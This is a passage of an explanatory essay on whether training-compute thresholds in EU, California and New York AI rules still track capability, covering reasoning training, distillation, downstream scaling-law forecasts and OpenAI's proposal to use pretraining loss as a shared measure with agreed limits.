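A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP keeps its meaning only if that much compute produces about the same capability however a developer spends it. This was roughly true while developers spent nearly all their compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind put pre-training's share at 90% to 99% when the EU drafted its Act. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training usually added about 1% to the total.

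From late 2024, developers began to release "reasoning" models. After pre-training, these models are trained further on problems such as mathematics and programming, and they work through a long chain of steps before answering. Researchers at Epoch AI and DeepMind compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high, the second of which had received reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test, they scored 50% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, so both the pairing and the amount of compute are guesses. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer during the test.

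The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it published one model's scores before and after reasoning training. The model, R1-Zero, initially solved 10% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. After 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 71%. That training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Total FLOP barely reflects such a change. A model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and another 10% of reasoning training would total 9.9 × 10²⁴, still below the EU threshold, even if its scores had risen as much as those in the OpenAI comparison. The EU, California and New York include this later training in their totals, but they give each FLOP the same weight.

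The clearest sign of the change is that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why. Most earlier language models had received about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training, which is all the training that comes afterwards. With the new methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, an extra $4 million of post-training would therefore help at least as much as an extra $400 million of pre-training.

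Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, the cost of a training run falls from $202 million to $22 million, which at Heim and Koessler's prices is a drop from about 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law would cover the more expensive model but not the cheaper one, although they perform equally well. These are round numbers, not estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the saving varies from test to test.

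Some of this shift can happen only once. Tripling post-training took little compute because there was so little post-training to begin with. As it grows to match pre-training, each further tripling requires about as much compute as tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training was growing about tenfold every four months and could not continue at that rate for much more than a year. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even if total compute and capability rise together again, the old thresholds will correspond to more capable models than they did in 2023.

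### Compute that the law leaves out

Developers also use compute to improve a model without training it directly. Under the EU guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Use of compute | Counts towards the EU threshold |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later training of the model itself | Yes |
| Generating private training data with AI, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
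| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one | No |
| Training a reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | No |

Distillation is probably the largest omission. A smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher", so its abilities depend partly on the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's language performance with 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need only 3 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. DistilBERT is much smaller than current models, so the ratio may not apply to them, but developers still use distillation. Meta distilled its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models from a larger one called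 Behemoth.

The gap matters more when a company trains a model on the answers of another company's model than when it distils its own. In the latter case, the company may already be subject to the law because the teacher is above the threshold. New York's original definition covered both cases if the teacher was a frontier model and the student cost more than $5 million.

Synthetic data, meaning training data that other models generate, can also take a lot of compute. Generating it with GPT-4o for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though phi-4 is an extreme case. The EU counts this compute if the data are private, but Executive Order 14110 did not count it. Reward models are harder to assess because companies publish little about them. OpenAI researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

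Even a complete count of training compute would not include capability gained after release. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a language model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other tools, without further training. Letting a model think for longer has a similar effect. The same model can therefore have different capabilities depending on the software around it and how much its user spends on running it.

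### Improvements in efficiency

Apart from these new techniques, researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. The compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year, according to the Epoch AI figure that Alexander used to check Cotra's forecast. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in late 2026. At the slower rate that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers, a halving every 16 months, it would take 2.1 × 10²⁴. In both cases, a developer could now reach that capability with compute well below the threshold.

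Improvements after pre-training add to this. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements were equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and those estimates predate reasoning models. Multiplying all these factors would probably exaggerate the change, because they may partly measure the same improvements.

A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability should fall as training becomes more efficient. A fixed level matters for some risks, since a model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. But the EU defines its target as the most advanced models of the day, and its guidelines state that this is not a fixed level. The largest training runs have grown a great deal since 2023, so a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP is unlikely to still be among the most advanced, and a threshold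 meant to catch only those models should rise. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology changes, but the two aims require opposite adjustments.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, but they still considered compute the best proxy available before a model's release. Because efficiency keeps improving, they advised against using compute to track specific levels of capability. They recommended that the threshold move with the frontier so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

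This support for Heim and Koessler is not entirely independent, since Heim helped write both studies. Erben and colleagues had little data on how companies divide their compute, and relied partly on informal conversations with employees. They said their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

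A fixed threshold covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a threshold will cover from the world's total AI compute. They assumed that this total grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers use 40% of it to train models for release, falling to 30% in 2027. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra's size used about 90% of the training compute.

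| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These are forecasts of how many models will cross each compute threshold, which may differ from how many each law will cover. For example, some companies will release models only in China, and California's revenue test exempts smaller firms from most duties. The forecast is also calibrated on earlier systems, because it assumes that developers will divide their compute as they did before reasoning models. If developers get better results from smaller training runs, fewer models may cross the thresholds than Kumar and Manning expect, even though the models are just as capable.

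They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This is close to the number that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine, whereas the fixed EU threshold would cover about ten times as many by the end of 2028. A drawback of the moving threshold is that developers would not know in advance whether a competitor's larger run was about to release them from the rules.

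### Selecting models for testing

The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk well enough to be used in this way, and warned that fixed thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. In their view, a threshold should serve only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself should then determine which safety measures its developer must take. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create. The number of users is a reasonable way to choose which platforms to examine first, even though it does not measure those risks.

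A filter can work with a much less accurate proxy than a measurement can. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training with the best current methods and 10²⁷ with ordinary ones. Compute alone can't show whether a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP has the ability. But a regulator who tests every model above 10²⁵ FLOP will find all the models that have it, with a tenfold margin for error. The regulator doesn't need to know whether a model at 10²⁷ FLOP is three or thirty times as capable as one at 10²⁶, because both get tested. In the formula C = k · P^a, the regulator needs only an upper limit on k and a rough idea of a, while measuring a particular model's capability requires both values for that model.

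A low threshold means that developers and regulators test many harmless models. That is acceptable if the first round of testing is cheap, and Heim and Koessler accordingly argue that cruder proxies should trigger lighter duties.

Hooker's warning about obsolescence still applies to a filter, though. If the best methods improve threefold a year, the tenfold margin in the example lasts about two years. After that, some models with the dangerous ability will fall below the threshold and nobody will test them. A single change, such as reasoning training, could use up the whole margin. Heim and Koessler expected the relation between compute and risk to shift gradually, but the first reasoning models appeared later in the year they published.

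The harm from missing a model depends on whether the law has another way to cover it. The EU can correct mistakes in both directions, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a distilled model that is well below 10²⁵ FLOP, though it first has to learn that the model is unusually capable. California has no other way to cover a model below the threshold. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators excluded these models. They also replaced the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers with an annual report that recommends changes to the Legislature.

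A filter also has to lead to a test. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their own safety frameworks and report incidents, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that no California law requires an outside audit of their models. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent verification mandatory. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat which companies the law should cover as one of the questions still open as California implements SB 53.

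The EU asks for evidence about the model itself, sometimes before the model exists. A provider that expects to cross the threshold has to notify the Commission in advance and submit any argument against the presumption with that notification. The guidelines therefore allow providers to submit forecasts of benchmark scores, including forecasts extrapolated from other models' results.

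## Predicting one model family's scores from other families

Predicting a model's benchmark scores from other models' results also relies on calibration from other systems, but researchers can test it more easily than most such methods. They can hide the scores of existing models, predict them from other models' scores, and measure the error. The source and target are usually model families, which are sets of models that a developer trains in the same way but in different sizes. These tests check only the predicted scores, not the capability behind them.

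### Two ways to get from compute to a score

Researchers call a formula that predicts benchmark scores a downstream scaling law. The two-stage method first predicts the model's loss and then converts the loss into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used these two formulas:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

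N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The second formula is an S-shaped curve that rises from b, roughly the score from guessing, towards a + b as the loss falls. The curve's midpoint is at L₀, and k sets its steepness. Researchers fit all the constants on small models.

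The direct method leaves out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used

−ln Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute and Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing.

Suppose two models trained with 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP have losses of 1.0 and 0.8 and scores of 20% and 40%. A forecaster wants to predict the score of a model trained with 10²² FLOP. With the direct method, −ln Q, where Q is the score, falls from 1.61 to 0.92, a factor of 0.57. Multiplying by the same factor for the next tenfold increase in compute gives 0.52, so the predicted score is e^−0.52, or 59%.

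The two-stage method first predicts the loss, which has fallen by a fifth and should fall by another fifth, to 0.64, if E is zero. It then converts the loss to a score. An S-curve from 0 to 100% that passes through both known points has k = 4.9 and L₀ = 0.717, and at a loss of 0.64 it also gives 59%. But if the loss is 10% higher than predicted, the score will be only 52%, so an error in the first stage carries over into the second.

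### Forecasts within one family

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to forecast the scores of two larger ones, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. The small models had the same architecture and mix of training data as the larger ones, and together used less than 1% of their compute. Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was about 4 percentage points. On four of them, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was under 2 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, where they missed by about 17% of the actual score. Errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated late in training. The researchers had already excluded two benchmarks as too noisy.

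Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the direct law on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, but was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score because the models solved so few problems.

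Krajewski and colleagues also compared the two methods and found an average relative error of 2.0% for the direct law and over 6% for the two-stage versions. This comparison may cover only some of the benchmarks, since the same paper reports a 4.7% error for the direct law over all twelve. Bhagia and colleagues had found two-stage prediction more accurate, with an average error of more than 30 points when they predicted scores in one step from model size and data. They had a harder task, because their targets used 80 and 200 times as much compute as their largest small model. Their models also varied in training data per parameter, while Krajewski and colleagues kept that ratio fixed in their comparison.

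Even a good scaling law applies only to models trained with the same recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues replaced their mix of web pages, code and mathematics with web text alone, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks after they re-estimated its constants, but the new models did no better than chance on mathematics and code. Predictions using the GSM8K constants from the first set of models would have wrongly shown steady gains.

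### Scores that resist prediction

Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.2. If a larger model gives them 0.4 and 0.45, it gets the question wrong even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the small model did.

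In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how the scoring method affects the correlation between scores and training compute in five model families. On about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions, the raw probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Measuring that probability relative to the other listed answers reduced the share of such questions to about 40%, and marking each answer simply right or wrong reduced it further.

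In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, fluctuated or showed no trend. The pattern for a single benchmark could also change between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Some of the irregularity came from limited data. BoolQ, for example, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

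These results are compatible with the small errors Krajewski and colleagues reported. They studied twelve popular benchmarks and fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. The 39% comes from a broader set of tasks, including ones on which small models had barely begun to improve.

On a hard benchmark, small models score near zero and leave no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with Delphi, a family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, these models score near zero until about 10²² FLOP, but the largest scores 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted on models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error by only one point.

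Their solution is to make the questions easier. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some of its words hidden. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The researchers then fitted a single curve to all the results:

score = S(β₁ · log C + β₂ · H + β₃)

H is the amount of help and S is an S-shaped curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling. In this formula, help and compute can substitute for each other. If β₂ were four times β₁ and the logarithm used base 10, showing the model half the solution would raise its predicted score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

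The best forecast for the largest Delphi model used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP and came within 3 points of the actual score. It relied on a stronger kind of hint, in which another model with access to the solution influences each word of the answer. Across Delphi and several families of Qwen and Gemma models, hints reduced the median forecast error on three hard benchmarks from 21 points to 4.3. Each forecast used only models from the same family as the model being predicted.

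| Forecast | Target's compute ÷ that of the largest model used for fitting | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | up to 6.7 | 2.0 on average |
| Bhagia and colleagues, eight benchmarks | 80 and 200 | about 4 on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K, standard law | 10 | 12 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K, standard law | 1,000 | 13 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K, with hints | 1,000 | within 3 |

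Forecasts over short distances are often better, but they can still fail. In the middle row, the standard law missed by 12 points over only a tenfold increase in compute because the smaller models' scores contained almost no information.

### Carrying a law over to another family

Most developers release only a few sizes of each model, too few to fit a separate law for each family. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore combined 77 public models from 21 families. They found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in its scores on standard benchmarks. The first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. They assumed that

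S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

logit(score) = β · S + α

where S is the set of three numbers and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns an S-curve into a straight line. The constants θ_f and ν_f belong to family f, while α and β are the same for every family. In terms of the earlier formula C = k · P^a, each family has its own k and a, but models with the same underlying capabilities get the same score however much compute they took.

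Ruan and colleagues fitted their law on 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tested it on 30 larger ones. They could often predict performance on tasks that other researchers had considered unpredictable, such as unscrambling words, and their predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, for which the forecasts also held up well.

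This success depends on the target model's own scores on other benchmarks, which are used to calculate S. Once a model has been tested on several benchmarks, the method can predict its score on a new one. But a developer cannot use the method to predict what a model from a new family will score for a given amount of compute without knowing θ_f and ν_f.

Skipping the family adjustment can lead to large errors. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted conversions from loss to score on models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They then applied them to Pythia, an older family trained on different data, and to OLMo-Hybrid, which has a different architecture. The errors were about four times as large as on the original models retrained from a new random starting point. They used the true loss of every target, so the extra error came entirely from the second stage,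 converting loss to score. The same loss corresponded to different scores in different families, so the families differed in more than how efficiently they turned compute into loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, cites a related finding that loss tracks capability across changes in size and architecture as long as the training data stay the same.

An average error can also hide large differences between families. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) tests how well a model's results on five benchmarks predict its results on the rest. On most datasets, the predictions were worse for a family missing from the source data. In a collection of tests for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, the method explained 87% of the variation in scores for one unseen family but only 32% for another.

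### How much data the new family has to supply

A single model may be enough to estimate a new family's efficiency, provided that its scores improve with scale at the same rate as those of other families. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, built their forecasts on this assumption. Sloth combines benchmark scores into a few skills, such as reasoning and knowledge, and models each skill as

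skill = α_f + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ log N · log D

Only the efficiency, α_f, differs between families. It accounts for everything else that affects the skill, including training data quality and any later fine-tuning.

A simplified example with one benchmark shows how the adjustment works. Suppose that in family A, a model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 20%, and the logit of the score rises by 0.8 with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula predicts a score of 55%. Family B's smallest model was also trained with 10²² FLOP but scores 30%. Keeping A's slope but starting from B's own score raises the forecast for B at 10²⁴ FLOP from 55% to 68%. If B's logit actually rises by 1.0 with each tenfold increase, its larger model will score 76%, and the forecast will be 8 points too low.

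Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on data from 30 families and 12 benchmarks. They gave it only the smallest model of each test family and compared its forecasts for the larger models with their actual scores. Its errors were often lower than those of scaling laws based on compute alone. On some benchmarks, a version that assumed the same efficiency for every family did nearly as well. The need for a family-specific adjustment also seemed to depend on the skill. Knowledge depended mostly on model size and training data, while instruction following depended more on the family, especially on whether the developer had fine-tuned the model for it.

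Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tried a similar shortcut for predicting loss, with data on 485 models. They took the effect of model size from earlier research and estimated the other constants from the new family. For OLMo, saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model were enough to predict the 7-billion-parameter model's loss to within 1%. For OPT-175B, a 2022 model from Meta, the error was 37% when they extrapolated from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion.

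An error of 15% in loss is serious. In the invented example, a loss 15% above the forecast would lower the score from the predicted 59% to 48%. A likely explanation for the difference between the two families is that the borrowed effect of model size suited OLMo better than OPT. The size of the extrapolation doesn't explain it, because the OLMo forecast covered a sevenfold increase in parameters and the best OPT forecast only a sixfold one. The borrowed effect also failed for a family with an older type of architecture, in which separate parts of the network process the input and generate the output.

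A developer who has started training the target can instead predict from the beginning of the run. Choshen and colleagues found that a reliable forecast of the final loss can require up to 30% of the full run. Hu and colleagues predicted scores from the first 20%. They trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 other runs, then gave it the target's early scores and details of its loss. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for standard S-curve laws.

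Another version of the network ignored loss and used only the target's early scores. It beat the standard laws on nine of the ten benchmarks listed, even though those laws were given the target's true loss at every later stage. Part of the gain may come from the network's greater flexibility, but the target's early scores still seem more useful than a perfect forecast of its loss combined with another family's conversion from loss to scores.

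*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) reports that, once a new model is finished, 50 to 100 carefully chosen questions are enough to predict its results on several benchmarks. The method also needs the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models its developers built it from.

Most of the accurate forecasts were therefore for models with the same training recipe, or used some of the new family's own results to adjust for it. The best forecasts also tended to be for models fairly close to ones with informative scores. A forecaster who knows only how much compute a rival's next model will use has none of these advantages.

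### Forecasts for later models

Training recipes also change over time, so a law that works across today's families may not work for next year's. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this with about 5,000 existing models and 2,400 newly evaluated ones (the Proteus-2k dataset). Because fine-tuning makes scores vary widely among models with the same pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, that score was 54% on the hardest questions of the MATH benchmark.

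They divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models would fall below the boundary. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that. Too many newer models scored above the boundary on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on an instruction-following test.

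This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. A share of 96% is within 2 points of the target, but it means twice as many models as expected exceeded the boundary, and it does not show by how much. Using compute also helped only moderately. A boundary that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points on average across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The test also covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so it did not involve extrapolating to larger models.

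The newly evaluated models extend the test to March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best of them still scored below the boundary from the earlier data. MATH was again the main exception, and the improvement there came mostly from models with the most compute. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These figures hold size constant but not compute, so longer training probably explains part of the rise.

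Updating such a boundary doesn't require testing every model. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundary with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and with 5% on two of the benchmarks, by choosing models that cover the full range of compute. But this kind of update is only possible once the new models exist. Forecasting further ahead on a benchmark like MATH also requires predicting how quickly training methods will improve.

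## Pretraining loss as a shared measure of intelligence

Early models score near zero on a new benchmark, and once later models score near 100%, it can no longer show which of them is better. A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, has stayed informative for longer. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes loss as a common measure of AI models' intelligence. He wants developers to publish their models' losses and agree on limits not to cross until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI also released the losses of its own models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, even though competitors can use them to judge the company's progress.

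### What OpenAI measured

The measurement uses a base model, meaning one that has finished pretraining but none of the later stages. The model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. If three tokens in a row had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3, or 0.80. Perplexity is e^L, here 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss itself.

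The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table lists the losses in Pachocki's essay and the abilities he connects with them. The perplexities assume that the losses use natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
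| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Research-level mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but expected to be transformative |

Pachocki's case depends on the view that pretraining creates a model's intelligence, and that later methods such as reinforcement learning bring out abilities already latent in the base model. If that is right, a measure of pretraining tracks the source of new abilities, whatever tasks people are testing at the time.

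Pachocki grants that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about OpenAI's graph. The published calibration is therefore a few pairs of losses and abilities, all from one developer, which Pachocki matched up after the abilities had appeared. A loss of 0.69 is outside the range of those pairs, so his forecast for it is vague. Mowshowitz also questions how much of the jump in mathematics came from the lower loss. Nearly everything about these models improved over the same years, so anything else that improved steadily would have tracked the new abilities too.

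### The proposed limits

Pachocki mainly worries that AI will speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began solving them one after another. He thinks the same could happen in deep learning, where researchers have sometimes overlooked simple ideas for years, and that many pretraining advances in quick succession are conceivable as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

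Pachocki therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer checks the reasoning a model writes before it answers. PYMNTS noted that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

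The essay lists four weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, above all in chain-of-thought reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, because every text is partly unpredictable.

The second weakness arises partly because a model that predicts text well also has to predict the mistakes in it. Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports. Equal changes in loss also need not mean equal changes in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an online essay about the vertical axes of AI progress charts, compares loss with human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

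### Converting loss into effective compute

A fall of 0.15 in loss means little by itself, so it helps to ask how much more effective compute it represents. The usual conversion is a shorter version of the scaling law that Bhagia and colleagues used:

L = E + A · C^(−α)

C is effective compute, and E is again the floor on loss, which exists because no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "sum". The longer law has separate terms for parameters and training data. If developers always divide their compute optimally between the two, the two exponents combine into a single exponent α, equal to their product divided by their sum. For example, two exponents of 0.3 give an α of 0.15.

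For two models on the same curve, A cancels:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

The next table applies this to OpenAI's figures with α = 0.15. This value and the three floors are illustrative because OpenAI has published neither. Each entry is the factor by which effective compute would have to grow for that step.

| Floor E | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | GPT-4 to the mathematics model (0.91 to 0.76) | The next step (0.76 to 0.69) |
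|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 21 | 8 |
| 0.65 | 6 | 310 | 850 |

The effective compute that a fall in loss represents depends on how far each model's loss is above the floor. With a floor of 0.5, that distance shrinks from 0.41 for GPT-4 to 0.26 for the mathematics model, a factor of 1.58. Raising 1.58 to the power 1/0.15, or about 6.7, gives a 21-fold increase in effective compute. With a floor of 0.65, the distance shrinks by more than half, and the same fall in loss represents about a hundred times as much effective compute as it would with a floor of zero.

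OpenAI's data are consistent with all three rows. The floor must be below 0.76, because a model has reached that loss, and below 0.68 if Pachocki is right about the next window. He says that close to the floor, progress in loss will seem to slow down while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. Reaching a limit set at 0.69 might therefore take a modest increase in intelligence or an enormous one.

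An independent estimate of effective compute can narrow this down. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts GPT-4 at perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. Every entry in the table's first column is below 10, so either α is below 0.15 for OpenAI's code or the two models are not on the same curve. If the true figure is 10, and we set α for each floor so that the formula gives 10 for that step, the step from GPT-4 to the mathematics model is about 140, 360 or 1,600 times, depending on the floor. Adding this estimate cuts the spread from a factor of 93 to a factor of 12, but it also multiplies the lowest answer by about 40. Redwood's figure is a rough guess, so these results are too.

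### The bend in early 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR, which published an analysis of OpenAI's data two days after their release. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, with Tom Cunningham) plots the loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

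If the steeper line continued, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window in about five to six months, compared with around three years on the earlier line.

The factor of seven comes from comparing OpenAI's recent models with a trend over time fitted to its earlier ones. The acceleration would be more surprising when compared with a scaling law fitted to the earlier models, because loss should fall more and more slowly as compute grows steadily. With a floor of 0.5, an α of 0.15 and effective compute growing tenfold a year, a developer's loss would fall from 0.91 to 0.79 after one year, 0.71 after two and 0.65 after three. For loss to fall faster, either effective compute has to grow faster or the models have to stop following the earlier scaling law.

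The relative acceleration hardly depends on the unknown constants. If the typical loss was 0.9 before the bend and 0.8 after it, the logarithm of effective compute grew about 8 times as fast after the bend with a floor of 0, and about 12 times as fast with a floor of 0.65, whatever the value of α. But with an α of 0.15 again, effective compute could have grown anywhere from fourfold to a thousandfold a year after the bend.

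A straight line also hides how unevenly loss fell in the earlier period. More than half of the fall from 0.99 came with GPT-4 in March 2023, after which GPT-4o (2024) and o3 (2025) had losses of about 0.90. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the METR analysis, gw (2026) suggests a simple explanation for the bend. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research in a model codenamed Spud around March 2026, and used the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime for several larger runs. The commenter does not insist that this is true but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

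OpenAI's account is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. A developer can use up a backlog of ideas and chips only once, so if the backlog explains most of the acceleration, five to six months is too short an estimate for the next window. Automation could keep the line steep over the next year or make it steeper. Nine months of data from one company are not enough to separate the effects of the two causes.

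### Similar loss, very different abilities

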